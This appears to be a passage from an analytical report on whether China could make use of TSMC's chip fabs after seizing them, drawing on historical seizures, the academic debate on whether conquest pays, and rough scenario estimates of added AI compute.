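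| SMIC | Logic at 7 nm | American engineers and many new machines | Staff, process and other foreign suppliers | Kept producing, with low yields and long cycle times |

Whether a plant had its own experienced staff seems to have mattered more than how advanced its chips were. SMIC makes much more difficult chips than Jinhua, yet it kept operating after the Americans left, while Jinhua's expansion stopped within days. SMIC's engineers had been running their process themselves, but Jinhua was still learning one from UMC. Jinhua also lost ASML as a supplier, while SMIC kept it, so we can't separate the effect of staff from that of suppliers with only these two plants to compare.

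The node also determined how many other companies could replace a lost supplier. Nexperia's Chinese managers could choose among several domestic fabs. YMTC could turn to Chinese toolmakers for some of its etching and deposition equipment. SMIC has no Chinese alternative to ASML's best DUV machines in any quantity, and no company anywhere makes an alternative to ASML's EUV machines.

The plants that did well also had time to prepare. Nexperia China had months of stock and was separating its computer systems from head office's long before it was cut off. SMIC had been on the US trade blacklist since December 2020, nearly two years before the American engineers left. Jinhua had almost no warning. China could prepare for a seizure by stockpiling parts and training engineers, but TSMC's suppliers and staff would be preparing too, and they would know far more about TSMC's machines.

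None of these plants had EUV machines, so they don't show how long an EUV line could run without ASML. But these cases make it less plausible that a captured fab would be permanently useless. Even Jinhua, which had the worst start, now produces memory chips in volume. Reaching that point took it up to eight years, though, and Nvidia has been releasing a new generation of AI processors about every two years.

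## Earlier seizures of industrial plants and technology

Jinhua and the other chip plants have been cut off for eight years at most. The results of older seizures of factories and engineers can be traced over decades, and political scientists have used these cases to debate whether conquering an industrial country still benefits the conqueror.

### Liberman and Brooks on the profits of conquest

Liberman (1996), in *Does Conquest Pay?*, argued that conquest can be profitable. A rich country has more to take than a poor one, but most scholars believed that a nationalistic population would use strikes, sabotage and slow work to keep that wealth from an occupier. Liberman thought a ruthless occupier could stop all three, because modern technology makes people easier to watch and city workers, unlike farmers, go hungry if they lose their wages.

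Liberman studied five occupations: Belgium and Luxembourg in the First World War, the Ruhr and Rhineland in 1923–24, Japan's empire, western Europe under the Nazis, and the Soviet bloc. The Nazi case fits his argument best. By most estimates, Germany took more than a third of France's national income in some years of the occupation. Belgium and the first phase of the Ruhr occupation yielded little, which he attributed to the occupiers' lack of ruthlessness. He considered it a conservative estimate that a conquered country is worth half as much economically as a committed ally.

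A captor can't expect half of TSMC's output on that basis, because Liberman's figure is an average over whole economies. Germany could burn Belgian coal whether or not it also got French wheat, but an accelerator needs all of its inputs, so a captor who lacked one of them could make nothing even with half of the others. Liberman also deliberately left out the cost of the war and any "economic sanctions imposed by states outside the empire", and those sanctions would be a large part of the problem for a captured fab.

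Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, accepted that repression often works but thought Liberman's sample was biased. Countries that resist fiercely are hard to conquer, so they rarely appear in a sample of occupied countries. France fell quickly in 1940 and was then easy to exploit, but Britain might have been much harder to exploit if Germany had conquered it. Liberman's only postwar case was the Soviet bloc, and Brooks thought it counted against Liberman's argument. A 1988 report to the Soviet premier put Soviet subsidies to Eastern Europe at $17 billion a year.

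Brooks's own argument is that companies now spread production across countries, so an invader captures less of it. An invader of a car-making country once got factories for nearly every part of the car. If it captured only a transmission plant today, it would have to build or convert factories for the other parts, or buy them. Even research now crosses borders. In 1992, IBM, Siemens and Toshiba agreed to share the cost of developing a chip. Machines also lose much of their value without the workers trained to operate and service them. An occupier can't easily tell whether an engineer is shirking or thinking about a hard problem, and few people will invest in risky new technology under a ruler who might confiscate the profits.

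These are mostly deductions. Brooks thought none of them was decisive alone and acknowledged that there had been too few recent conquests for a strong test. His description of divided production fits TSMC closely. His point about investment matters less in the first few years, because a captor could gain a lot from TSMC's existing processes without inventing anything.

Brooks expected foreign buyers to abandon a captured supplier because they usually have alternatives. This applies less well to China and TSMC, because TSMC's leading-edge fabs are a vital part of the supply chain, and Brooks allowed that a captor holding such a part might have some leverage over buyers.

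Brooks also argued that rich states no longer need conquest, because their companies can buy what they want abroad. He wrote that the United States has no reason to invade Canada when American firms already control much of Canadian industry. Export controls prevent Chinese companies from buying EUV machines and the best AI processors, so China has a motive for seizure that Brooks thought advanced economies had largely lost.

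### Supply chains as a deterrent

In *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (*Review of International Political Economy*, 2026), Pham and Scholten build on Brooks and argue that the type of goods countries trade matters more for peace than the amount. An invader can capture an oil field and pump the oil, but it can't capture the foreign parts and materials that a complicated product needs. If TSMC could make leading-edge chips from Taiwanese inputs alone, they write, the incentives would favour a Chinese invasion.

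To test this, Pham and Scholten examined international crises and whether each one escalated. They used qualitative comparative analysis, in which researchers record which conditions were present in each case and look for combinations that regularly go with a particular outcome. They conclude that trade through global value chains, in which companies in several countries contribute to one product, promotes peace on the whole. They also include a case study of the chip supply chain between Taipei, Beijing and Washington.

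This method identifies patterns but doesn't estimate how much an irreplaceable supplier lowers the chance of war. It is also difficult to use it to separate the effects of conditions that tend to occur together. Countries that share complicated supply chains are often also rich or allied, and might have stayed at peace anyway.

The amount of trade may matter more than Pham and Scholten suggest. In *The "Peace Dividend" of International Trade*, Feng, Huang and colleagues studied pairs of countries from 1962 to 2014, when air transport improved relative to shipping. This changed trade between some countries more than others for reasons unrelated to their politics. They found that more trade made conflict less likely and less intense. The two findings may overlap, because goods that travel by air tend to be light and valuable, like chips and precision parts.

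Even if supply chains deter war, that is evidence only of what governments expect a conquest to bring, and they could be wrong about how long a captured plant would run. The deterrent could also weaken or backfire. Pham and Scholten cite Dale Copeland's theory that dependence keeps the peace only while leaders expect to go on trading. A country that expects its suppliers to cut it off has less to lose by fighting. Pham and Scholten believe American export controls are slowly removing the deterrent by pushing China to replace its foreign suppliers.

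### How the older cases compare with a fab

No earlier seizure closely resembles the capture of a leading-edge fab, but each of these four cases shares some of its difficulties.

| Case | Outside suppliers | Technical change | Staff | Physical danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge fab in Taiwan | Many, some irreplaceable | A new node every two or three years | Some would probably flee or refuse to work | High in an invasion, low in a share purchase |
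| Soviet removals from Germany, from 1945 | German materials, mostly replaceable in time | Slow for cameras, fast for rockets and jets | Thousands of Germans, many taken by force | Low, because the war was over |
| East German chips, 1980s | Western machines under embargo | Memory chips quadrupled in capacity about every three years | The country's own engineers | None |
| Suez Canal, 1956 | Very few | Very slow | Most foreign pilots left, but local staff stayed | Low until the invasion |
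| Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, since 2022 | Fuel, control systems, water and grid power | Slow | About 3,000 Ukrainians signed Russian contracts | Constant |

### What the Soviet Union took from Germany

Soviet crews dismantled more than 2,000 factories in their zone of Germany after 1945, which by most estimates made up about a third of the zone's industrial capacity. The optics company Zeiss, in Jena, lost 94% of its machines. In October 1946 Soviet troops also put more than 2,000 German specialists on trains to the Soviet Union, nearly 300 of them from Zeiss.

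Some of these transfers worked well. The Arsenal factory in Kyiv received the tooling for Zeiss's Contax camera and in 1947 began making its own version, the Kiev, at first with many German parts. Soviet lens makers used captured German glass until it ran low, then had to recalculate the lenses for Soviet glass. Arsenal was still making much the same camera, a 1936 design, in the 1980s. A country that seized a chip plant and had to switch photoresists would face a similar problem with far smaller tolerances. It also couldn't keep selling the same design for decades, because an AI processor loses most of its advantage within a few years.

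Rockets were harder to copy. The V-2 contained 86 kinds of steel, and Soviet industry could supply only 32 of them in 1947, according to the memoirs of Boris Chertok, a Soviet engineer who worked on the project in Germany. The Soviet copy, the R-1, flew successfully in October 1948 and entered service in November 1950, more than five years after the first Soviet teams had reached the German rocket works. But building it taught Soviet engineers enough to make better rockets, and they were already testing a missile with twice the range. German specialists in Kuibyshev also helped develop the engine that still powers Russia's Tu-95 bombers.

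These successes support the idea that a captured EUV line could teach China a lot even if it made few chips. However, Soviet factories could eventually make every material the R-1 needed, and nobody expected the missile to outperform the latest American one. The first copies were useful because building a rocket doesn't require a thousand-step manufacturing process with a 45% yield.

Zeiss's recovery after the Second World War suggests that its staff mattered more than its machines. American troops reached Jena before the Soviets and took about 80 Zeiss managers and scientists west in June 1945. Those people founded a new Zeiss works in Oberkochen, which now makes the mirrors for ASML's EUV machines. The employees who stayed in Jena rebuilt the original plant, even though the Soviets had taken almost all its equipment. Both groups wanted to succeed and had decades to do it, so they aren't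 a good guide to what unwilling engineers would achieve in a year or two.

The Soviet government also learned that factories were often more useful where they stood. Many of the machines it dismantled in Germany rusted beside railway lines or arrived without essential parts. In 1946 Moscow turned about 200 large plants into Soviet-owned companies that stayed in Germany, kept their German workers and sent much of their output to the Soviet Union. These companies soon made at least a fifth of the Soviet occupation zone's industrial goods.

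Brooks concedes that the Soviet Union gained a lot from East Germany in those years, but he thinks poor returns from the rest of Eastern Europe largely offset this. Of these examples, the Soviet-owned companies are the closest to what Liberman had in mind. They could draw on a German industrial region that the Soviet army already controlled, so a Western embargo could harm them much less than it would harm a fab.

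### East Germany's megabit chip

Forty years later, the rebuilt Zeiss works in Jena was leading an attempt to copy Western memory chips. East Germany had decided in 1977 to build its own microelectronics industry, and in the second half of the 1980s it invested about 14 billion marks in the industry. A Western embargo covered the best machines and designs, so East Germany's foreign intelligence service and a secret trading organisation bought or stole what they could. The country secretly bought technology for 256-kilobit memory chips from Toshiba. It also built small numbers of its own lithography machines.

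In September 1988 the head of Zeiss presented East Germany's leader, Erich Honecker, with a sample of a one-megabit chip. Toshiba had been mass-producing chips of that capacity since about 1986. The East German version had not reached high-volume production when the state collapsed.

The simpler 256-kilobit chip shows how expensive the effort was. It cost 534 East German marks to make, compared with a world price of four to five West German marks. At the planners' internal exchange rate of about 4.4 to 1, the production cost was

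534 / 4.4 ≈ 121 West German marks

or 24 to 30 times the world price. That is about as wasteful as the earlier example of a fab with a 2% yield.

Copying raised productivity elsewhere in the East German economy. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) linked East German informants' reports to productivity in different industries. It estimated that without the spying, the productivity gap with West Germany would have been 6.3 percentage points wider at the end of the Cold War. The gains were largest in industries already close to the West German level.

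East Germany faced an embargo and rapidly advancing foreign technology, as a captor in Taiwan would. Its engineers had to catch up with each generation of memory while foreign companies were already working on the next. But it never had a complete working fab from a leading chipmaker, and it tried to support a whole chip industry with a population of about 17 million. China is much larger and much closer to the leading edge. By Glitz and Meyersson's reasoning, it should gain more from captured technology than East Germany did.

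The case also shows that a government may keep up unprofitable production for years. East Germany kept making chips at a huge loss because it couldn't rely on buying them. Beijing might do the same with accelerators, but if each one used 25 times the usual materials, a captured fab's limited supplies would run out much sooner.

### The Suez Canal without its pilots

Egypt's seizure of the Suez Canal Company in 1956 is the best-known example of a seizure that went better than experts predicted. President Gamal Abdel Nasser nationalised the company, which had mostly British and French owners, on 26 July. Only about 40 of its roughly 200 canal pilots were Egyptian. The company said that pilots needed long training, and British leaders doubted that Egypt could run the canal without the foreign pilots.

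Most of the Suez Canal's foreign pilots left in mid-September 1956. The remaining pilots worked longer hours, and new ones came from countries including Greece and the Soviet Union. About 250 ships passed through the canal in the first week after the departures, or 36 a day, compared with an average of 40 a day in 1955.

The canal closed only after Israel, Britain and France attacked at the end of October. Egypt sank dozens of ships to block it, and a United Nations salvage operation took until April 1957 to clear it completely. Traffic then rose above its old level.

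| Year | Ships through the canal |
|---|---|
| 1955, the last full year under the company | 14,666 |
| 1958, the first full year after the reopening | 17,842 |

The British and French had reasons to exaggerate how much the Suez Canal depended on them, just as TSMC and Taiwan's government have reasons to exaggerate how much the fabs depend on them. Suez is a good reason to ask exactly what the departing staff know and how quickly someone else could learn it.

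Experienced sea captains could learn the Suez Canal route in weeks. The canal needed dredging and tugs but no steady supply of specialised parts, and the channel had changed little in decades. A badly piloted ship also runs aground the same day, whereas a fab engineer may wait months to find out about an error. Most of the canal's workers other than the pilots were on Egypt's side, because Egypt had taken over a company on its own territory.

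Running the Suez Canal therefore resembles the easiest parts of running a captured fab. China could replace the people who run the power plant, move the wafers or manage the warehouses about as easily as Egypt replaced the canal's pilots, but it couldn't hire EUV process engineers on the open market. The blocked channel is a closer match for a fab in wartime, because a few days of fighting and deliberate obstruction did far more damage than the pilots' walkout.

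### The Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant

Russia's capture of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, Europe's largest, is the only one of these cases still in progress. The plant has six reactors with a total capacity of 6 gigawatts. Five were running when Ukraine extended one reactor's licence in 2017, according to World Nuclear News' *Zaporozhe 3 enters next 10 years of operation*. Russian troops seized the plant in March 2022, and Ukrainian staff kept it generating under occupation for six months. It has produced no electricity since 11 September 2022, according to the Russian news site The Insider.

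All six reactors at the seized Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant remain in cold shutdown, even though Russia seems well placed to run them. Soviet engineers designed the reactors, and Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, runs others of the same type. Russia's regulator has issued operating licences for Units 1, 2 and 6. Rosatom planned to apply for the other three by the end of 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Russian regulator issues operating licence for second Zaporizhzhia unit*. Rosatom also has an approved plan for restarting the plant.

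Rosatom gives danger as its main reason for not restarting the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. Its chief executive, Alexey Likhachev, said in March 2026 that the plant could restart only when the risk of a military strike had been "completely eliminated", according to TASS's *IAEA head informed of licenses for Zaporozhye NPP power units*. The area had 143 air raid alerts in one week of November, according to Report's *IAEA seeks local ceasefire after Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant loses external power* (2026). Drone strikes killed workers at the site on 30 October and 9 November, according to Kyiv Independent's *Localized ceasefire in effect for crucial Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant repairs*.

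Even a stopped reactor needs electricity to cool its fuel. Before the war the plant had ten external power lines, according to *Update 343* from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). By November 2026 only one still worked, and military activity reportedly cut it on the 25th. The plant ran on diesel generators for ten days and switched off its heating to save fuel. Repair crews restored the line on 5 December, during the ninth local ceasefire the IAEA had negotiated, according to an agency post quoted by the Greek newspaper Protothema.

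That was the plant's 28th complete loss of outside power in 57 months, or about one every two months. At that rate, a wafer that takes four months to make would go through two blackouts on average, so a fab under those conditions might never finish an advanced chip.

The plant also has supply problems that resemble a fab's. Its reactors use fuel from the American company Westinghouse, and nearly all of its automation equipment is Ukrainian, according to Lidovky.cz's *Hrozí nový Černobyl?*. About 3,000 Ukrainian employees had to sign contracts with Rosatom, and some who refused faced arrest or trial. A former employee said that the specialists who remain fix only small things like pumps and valves, and that the Russians repair some equipment but don't understand the automation. Both he and Ukraine's nuclear company, which makes similar claims and wants the plant back, have reason to stress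 what Russia can't do.

According to RBC-Ukraine, Ukraine's energy ministry gives further reasons why a restart would be unsafe, including a lack of qualified staff and the loss of the Kakhovka Reservoir, which supplied cooling water. With so many obstacles, we can't tell whether Rosatom could run the plant in peacetime. The failure to restart it is therefore weak support for Liu's claim that a captor lacks the necessary knowledge and suppliers. It is much stronger evidence that a captured plant near a front line can produce nothing for years, even when the captor's engineers know the basic design.

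A captor in Taiwan could take more risks than Rosatom and attempt a restart before every threat had gone, because a failure would ruin wafers and perhaps machines but wouldn't contaminate the surrounding region. It would also be in a much better position if the fighting ended quickly. If Taiwan's forces kept fighting, or its allies kept striking the island's ports and power lines, the captor might hold TSMC's fabs for years without being able to run them.

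## How much compute a seizure could add, and how soon

If the fighting ended and repairs began, the output of TSMC's fabs would depend on which suppliers and employees China still had. The three scenarios below, each starting in January 2027, give rough estimates of that output. In the first, China captures the plants but loses the foreign suppliers and most of the staff. In the second, the suppliers leave but many of the staff stay. In the third, China gains control of TSMC without a war and the suppliers keep serving it. These are illustrations, not forecasts, because several inputs are guesses.

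The results are in H100-equivalents (H100e), Epoch's measure based on peak arithmetic speed.

### What Taiwan produces now

TSMC started nearly 150,000 wafers a month at 3 nm in the first half of 2026. It could reach 180,000 early in the fourth quarter, plus more than 80,000 at 2 nm, according to press sources cited in TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026). Global Semi Research expects 200,000 to 220,000 wafers a month at 3 nm in Taiwan alone by the end of the year.

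Until recently, most leading-edge wafers went into phones, computers and network equipment. The four largest American designers of AI chips used only about 11% of the world's supply of these wafers in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), although they took most of TSMC's CoWoS packaging and, by late 2025, nearly all HBM. AI's share has grown quickly at 3 nm, where SemiAnalysis estimates that it takes just under 60% of output in 2026 and will take 86% in 2027, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*.

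If AI's share is 60%, it uses about 108,000 of the 180,000 wafers a month. Those wafers could supply about 1.8 million accelerators a month, with 64 large dies per wafer, a 51% yield and two dies per accelerator. The world's HBM supply, about 7.6 million stacks a month, is enough for only 950,000. Nvidia and Google together ship roughly 760,000 a month, so memory looks like the tighter limit. This check is loose because some AI wafers become server processors or network chips, and the memory figure is partly based on Nvidia's shipments.

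The five largest suppliers of AI chips shipped about 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*. Quarterly shipments are growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so shipments in 2026 would total roughly 33 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Google owns about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world's total. If that total, about 20 million, was the stock at the end of 2025, the world will have about 53 million by the end of 2026.

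### The assumptions

| Quantity | Assumed value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell accelerator | 2.4 H100e, with two dies and eight HBM stacks | Three times an Ascend 910C |
| Huawei Ascend with eight HBM stacks | 1.2 H100e after two years, 2.4 after five | Guess based on Huawei's plans |
| Blackwell dies from 10,000 wafers a month | Enough for 36,000 accelerators a month at 0.5 defects per cm², or 163,000 at 0.1 | The clustered yield model |
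| Modules that survive packaging | 80% | Epoch's assumption for Huawei |
| HBM from Micron's plants in Taiwan before the seizure | 670,000 stacks a month | Half of Micron's estimated output |

The two wartime scenarios count Micron's plants as well as TSMC's because China already has more 7 nm dies than memory to pair with them. The Ascend 910C uses two dies of about 665 mm², according to Epoch AI, and about 80 of those fit on a wafer. Even 20,000 wafers a month at a 40% yield would supply enough dies for 3.8 million accelerators a year, while Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million accelerators of all types in 2026. Patel and colleagues thought SMIC would have three times that wafer capacity by then.

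Restarting a 7 nm line in Taiwan would therefore add almost no compute. The country that seized the plants would gain only if it obtained more memory, or if it used TSMC's EUV lines to make processors that do more computation with the same memory.

### Plants without suppliers or most of their staff

The captor makes no accelerators from scratch in the first year, but it might assemble some from parts it finds at the packaging plants, which receive memory from South Korea and elsewhere. Suppose the plants hold two weeks of the world's HBM supply, or 3.8 million stacks, and half of it survives along with enough suitable dies. If each accelerator uses eight stacks and 80% of the assembled modules work, the captor gets 190,000 accelerators. At 3.9 H100e each, Nvidia's average for 2026, they would add about 740,000 H100e, slightly less than Huawei's output for the year.

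That gain would come only once, and both the two weeks and the surviving half are guesses. Memory stacks are also small enough for departing staff to take away or smash.

Two years after a seizure, engineers from the Chinese memory maker CXMT might have restored a tenth of Micron's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) production in Taiwan. Paired with Huawei's Ascend dies from the mainland, this memory would add the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100s a year. After five years, they might have restored a quarter of production, and the gain would be about 500,000 H100 equivalents a year. Neither figure includes any output from TSMC's fabs. The five-year gain is larger partly because Huawei's chips should be faster by then. Epoch expects the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, to be the first to come close to Nvidia's B200.

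The low estimate is zero throughout because the captor at first lacks people who can run the machines and later lacks memory. The total for the first two years depends most on whether the memory at the packaging plants survives.

### Plants that keep many of their staff

With experienced engineers, the captor could run about six EUV machines and use the others for parts. If it needed four months to restart the line and eight months to process the first wafers, the first accelerators would appear after a year. It could then make 200,000 H100e of Blackwells a year by starting 2,500 wafers a month at the higher defect density and using about a tenth of Micron's normal output in Taiwan.

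Suppose that by the end of the second year the EUV line processes 10,000 wafers a month and Micron's plants are back to a quarter of their earlier output. The line would then supply enough dies for 36,000 accelerators a month, but Micron's plants would supply enough memory for only 21,000. The captor could fit the other 15,000 with Chinese memory that would otherwise go into Ascends, but it would gain only the difference in speed between those accelerators and the Ascends they displaced. Altogether, the captor would add about 700,000 H100e a year.

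| Change to the two-year case | Added H100e a year |
|---|---|
| None | 700,000 |
| Defect density of 0.1 per cm² instead of 0.5 | 2.1 million |
| No memory from Micron's plants | 400,000 |
| No working EUV line | 200,000 |

Defect density makes the biggest difference, so the outcome depends heavily on how many process engineers stay and how well they work. The best outcome would also need 1.1 million stacks of Chinese HBM a month, about three-quarters of what CXMT might be making by the end of 2028.

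The line could also stop once the captured EUV photoresist spoiled. Unless China developed a substitute or smuggled in fresh supplies, it would get only the 200,000 H100e that come from Micron's memory.

The DUV lines would last longer, but they would mostly make 7 nm dies that China doesn't need. The lines are also becoming scarcer, as Global Semi Research reports that TSMC is refitting Fab 15B, its main 7 nm plant, to add 25,000 wafers a month at 3 nm. China might do better to send DUV machines and spare parts to SMIC, which would be losing its own foreign suppliers.

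By the fifth year, the EUV machines have worn out. If the captor has restored half of Micron's production in Taiwan, that memory, paired with Huawei's processors of that time, is enough for about 1 million H100e a year. Memory now limits output, and TSMC's fabs again add almost nothing.

### Control without a war

In Collins and Erickson's scenario for the share purchase, China's leader, Xi Jinping, calls TSMC's main suppliers and customers during the military exercises. He assures them that their shipments are safe and that coal and gas will still reach the power stations that serve the fabs. The heads of SMIC and of China's national chip investment fund then offer to buy the shares, with credit from the country's sovereign wealth fund.

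A 51% stake in TSMC would cost $153 billion at the company's depressed market value of $300 billion. The same money would buy about 3.8 million of Nvidia's B300 accelerators at $40,000 each, if the US government allowed the sale and Nvidia could make that many.

Production continues in this scenario, so China's gain depends on how much of it the new owners can redirect. They would control the fabs' schedules but not Nvidia's designs or SK Hynix's memory. Washington could let suppliers keep serving TSMC but still ban exports of AI processors to China, in which case China might gain nothing at first. Collins and Erickson think Beijing might choose to keep selling chips to American companies, because those companies' dependence would strengthen those in Washington who oppose a confrontation.

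Suppose instead that a tenth of Nvidia's accelerators went to China, close to the 9% of TSMC's revenue that came from Chinese companies in 2025. Epoch expects Nvidia's output to rise from 23 million H100e in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028. If output were about 48 million in 2027, a tenth would give China roughly 5 million in the first year and 10 million in the second. If output then stayed level, China would still get 10 million a year after five years. Each further tenth China redirected would add another 10 million a year.

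China could gain some compute even if Nvidia and the Korean memory makers refused to cooperate. Huawei could redesign its processors for TSMC's 3 nm process in 15 to 24 months and use Chinese HBM. Epoch expects that memory to support about 1 million H100e of Huawei's output in 2028. If the redesigned processors got three times as much compute from each gigabyte, the total would be about 3 million H100e, a gain of 2 million.

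Collins and Erickson suggest that the new owners might also move the industry over time by stopping TSMC from investing in Arizona, building new fabs in China and pressing foreign suppliers to set up there. To give TSMC's staff a financial reason to oppose a takeover, Collins and Erickson propose granting them large blocks of shares that would become void under Chinese control.

| Scenario | Added H100e a year after one year | After two years | After five years | Limiting input | Most important assumption |
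|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers and most staff leave | 0 | 0–0.1 million | 0–0.5 million | Staff, then memory | Survival of memory at the packaging plants |
| Many staff stay | 0–0.2 million | 0–2.1 million | 0–1 million | EUV photoresist, then memory | Defect density |
| Suppliers keep serving TSMC | 0–5 million | 0–10 million | 0–10 million | Consent of chip designers and memory makers | Share of output redirected |

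The table leaves out the one-off gain of up to 740,000 H100e from captured parts, which is possible in both wartime scenarios.

### What China would give up

An invasion would probably end China's imports of accelerators. The American think tank IFP reports that Nvidia had made 250,000 H200s for China by early 2026. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so these chips would add 250,000 H100e if delivered. But TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (August 2026) described successful H200 shipments as highly uncertain and forecast that domestic products would take nearly 90% of the Chinese high-end market.

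Smuggling has been a steadier source. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That averages 220,000 a year over three years. With the H200s included, China could lose around 500,000 H100e of imports a year.

Chinese companies also rent advanced processors from foreign cloud providers. Nobody has published a reliable total, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*. US rules issued in November 2026 target this kind of remote access, and an invasion would presumably end whatever access remains.

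The loss of foreign parts and materials for China's own fabs would matter more. Epoch calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030 if Chinese HBM capacity grew 18-fold from the end of 2026, which it calls optimistic. A tenfold increase would give roughly 7 to 10 million.

An embargo that cut this output by a tenth would deprive China of 0.7 to 1 million H100e a year. That would offset most or all of the best five-year result in the wartime scenarios. A tenth is a modest assumption because the fabs would lose the suppliers who maintain their machines.

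A war therefore looks like a bad way for China to get accelerators. But if its leaders invaded for other reasons, China would lose the imports and spare parts whether or not it tried to run TSMC's fabs. Restarting a small part of production could then be worthwhile, even though the war had reduced China's compute supply overall.

In a coerced purchase that suppliers accepted, by contrast, China would keep its imports and its own fabs would go on expanding, so almost all the compute it gained from TSMC would be extra. China would be gambling that Washington and its allies wouldn't impose an embargo after all.

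### Compute denied to rivals

China could also improve its relative position by stopping production at the fabs, which wouldn't require running or even capturing them. A blockade or a few missiles could be enough.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that an invasion of Taiwan would hurt the West's ability to develop and use AI much more than China's. They point out that the West depends on Taiwan for high-end AI chips, while China spends as much on its chip industry every year as the United States committed in its CHIPS Act. They think an invasion could reverse the West's advantage in chips and give China a decisive lead in AI.

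The essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* similarly predicts that China would gain little from TSMC at first, because TSMC's engineers would be hard to win over. The main immediate effect would be the loss of Taiwan's production for everyone, while China's own fabs would be hard to stop without bombing them.

The figures for new chips support both arguments. About 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and 10% in China, according to Epoch. If the United States gets the same share of this year's 33 million H100e, it would lose about 24 million a year in a complete stop. That is more than ten times China's largest gain in the wartime scenarios and nearly 50 times its possible losses of imported chips.

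But existing chips would keep working. At the same share, the United States would have about 38 million H100e at the end of 2026, and China perhaps 3 to 5 million. If Huawei followed Epoch's path to 1 million a year in 2028 and 7 to 18 million in 2030, China would have around 14 to 29 million at the end of 2030. Even if nobody outside China made another accelerator, the United States would probably still have more compute, though some of its chips would be wearing out. An embargo would also slow Huawei down.

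Hendrycks and colleagues are probably right about which side would lose more new compute. A decisive Chinese lead is much less certain, because China's fabs would have to grow under embargo for years while the West failed to build replacements for Taiwan's.

The wider economic damage could fall more heavily on China, whose factories use large numbers of ordinary chips. Epoch estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as America's. A study that the Semiconductor Industry Association commissioned in 2022 found that a blockade of Taiwan could reduce economic output by 16% in China and 11% in the United States, according to Finviz. UMC and PSMC, which run older fabs in Taiwan, are important suppliers of chips for cars, factories and consumer goods, according to Insurance Journal (2026). It also reports that industries using chips directly produce almost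 $6 trillion a year worldwide. Beijing would have to value its relative position in AI very highly to accept such a loss.

### Would China invade for compute?

In a simulation called Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and technology companies competing to develop transformative AI. They have often decided that seizing chip plants would add usable compute. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. In about a third of the most recent games, compute was the main reason for China's actions toward Taiwan, and Chinese forces captured TSMC's fabs.

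These captures set American companies back significantly, and China sometimes gained compute by restarting production. But the disruption usually slowed AI development without stopping it, and the facilitators concluded that Taiwan generally didn't decide the outcome. They also worried that their games had TSMC's Arizona site starting production too early, but its first fab began volume production a few months after the last game.

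The games are better evidence of how people think about an AI race than of what Beijing would do. Most players came from the United States and Europe, and many were less comfortable playing Chinese roles. The rules made AI the central prize and compute one of the main ways to win it, so players had more reason to fight over chips than real leaders might. The article also doesn't explain how a captured fab got its spare parts or photoresist.

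Cliff and Taiwan News, by contrast, rank the symbolic value of unification and the leaders' hold on power well above chips. Collins and Erickson also describe control of Taiwan as Beijing's ultimate political goal, although they call the chip industry a strategic prize. Chen Wenling's call to seize TSMC suggests that chips matter more than these sources say, but she was not announcing policy.

If chips rank low among Beijing's priorities, convincing it that it couldn't run the fabs would do little to prevent an invasion. But as AI becomes more powerful, it could matter more to China's leaders, so their past priorities may not predict their future ones.

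### How plants outside Taiwan change the sum

A small fab with willing suppliers could produce more compute than a captor could at best in wartime. At the lower defect density, 10,000 wafers a month would provide dies for 163,000 accelerators a month. If these used Blackwell processors and 98% of the modules worked, the fab would add about 4.6 million H100e a year. The accelerators would need about 16 million HBM stacks a year, less than a fifth of current world supply, most of which comes from South Korea.

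TSMC's Arizona site is the obvious candidate for seizure, and TrendForce reports that the company has announced another 3 nm fab there and one in Japan. Intel's most advanced line, at Fab 52 in Arizona, may be able to process about 40,000 wafers a month, according to Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one*, but that figure is uncertain. Nvidia would have to redesign its processors before Intel or Samsung could make them, which would take a year or two.

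Packaging would be the more urgent problem, since chips made in America still went to Taiwan for it in April 2026. Packaging 163,000 Blackwells a month would take about 10,000 CoWoS wafers, or 8% of TSMC's target capacity. Without an alternative to Taiwan's packaging plants, the dies from Arizona would go into storage, as would a captor's dies if it had no memory to go with them.

American companies could also divert wafers from phone and computer chips to AI chips. This would have freed a lot of capacity in 2025, when AI chips used only about a tenth of the world's leading-edge wafers. It would free much less in 2027 if AI chips already take 86% of TSMC's 3 nm output by then.

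The balance will depend on how quickly the United States and China each reduce their dependence on Taiwan. *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* warns that the United States would become much more vulnerable to a disruption if China reduced its dependence significantly faster. Halting TSMC's production would help China most in the years when Huawei had enough domestic memory to expand and the United States still couldn't package its own accelerators in volume.
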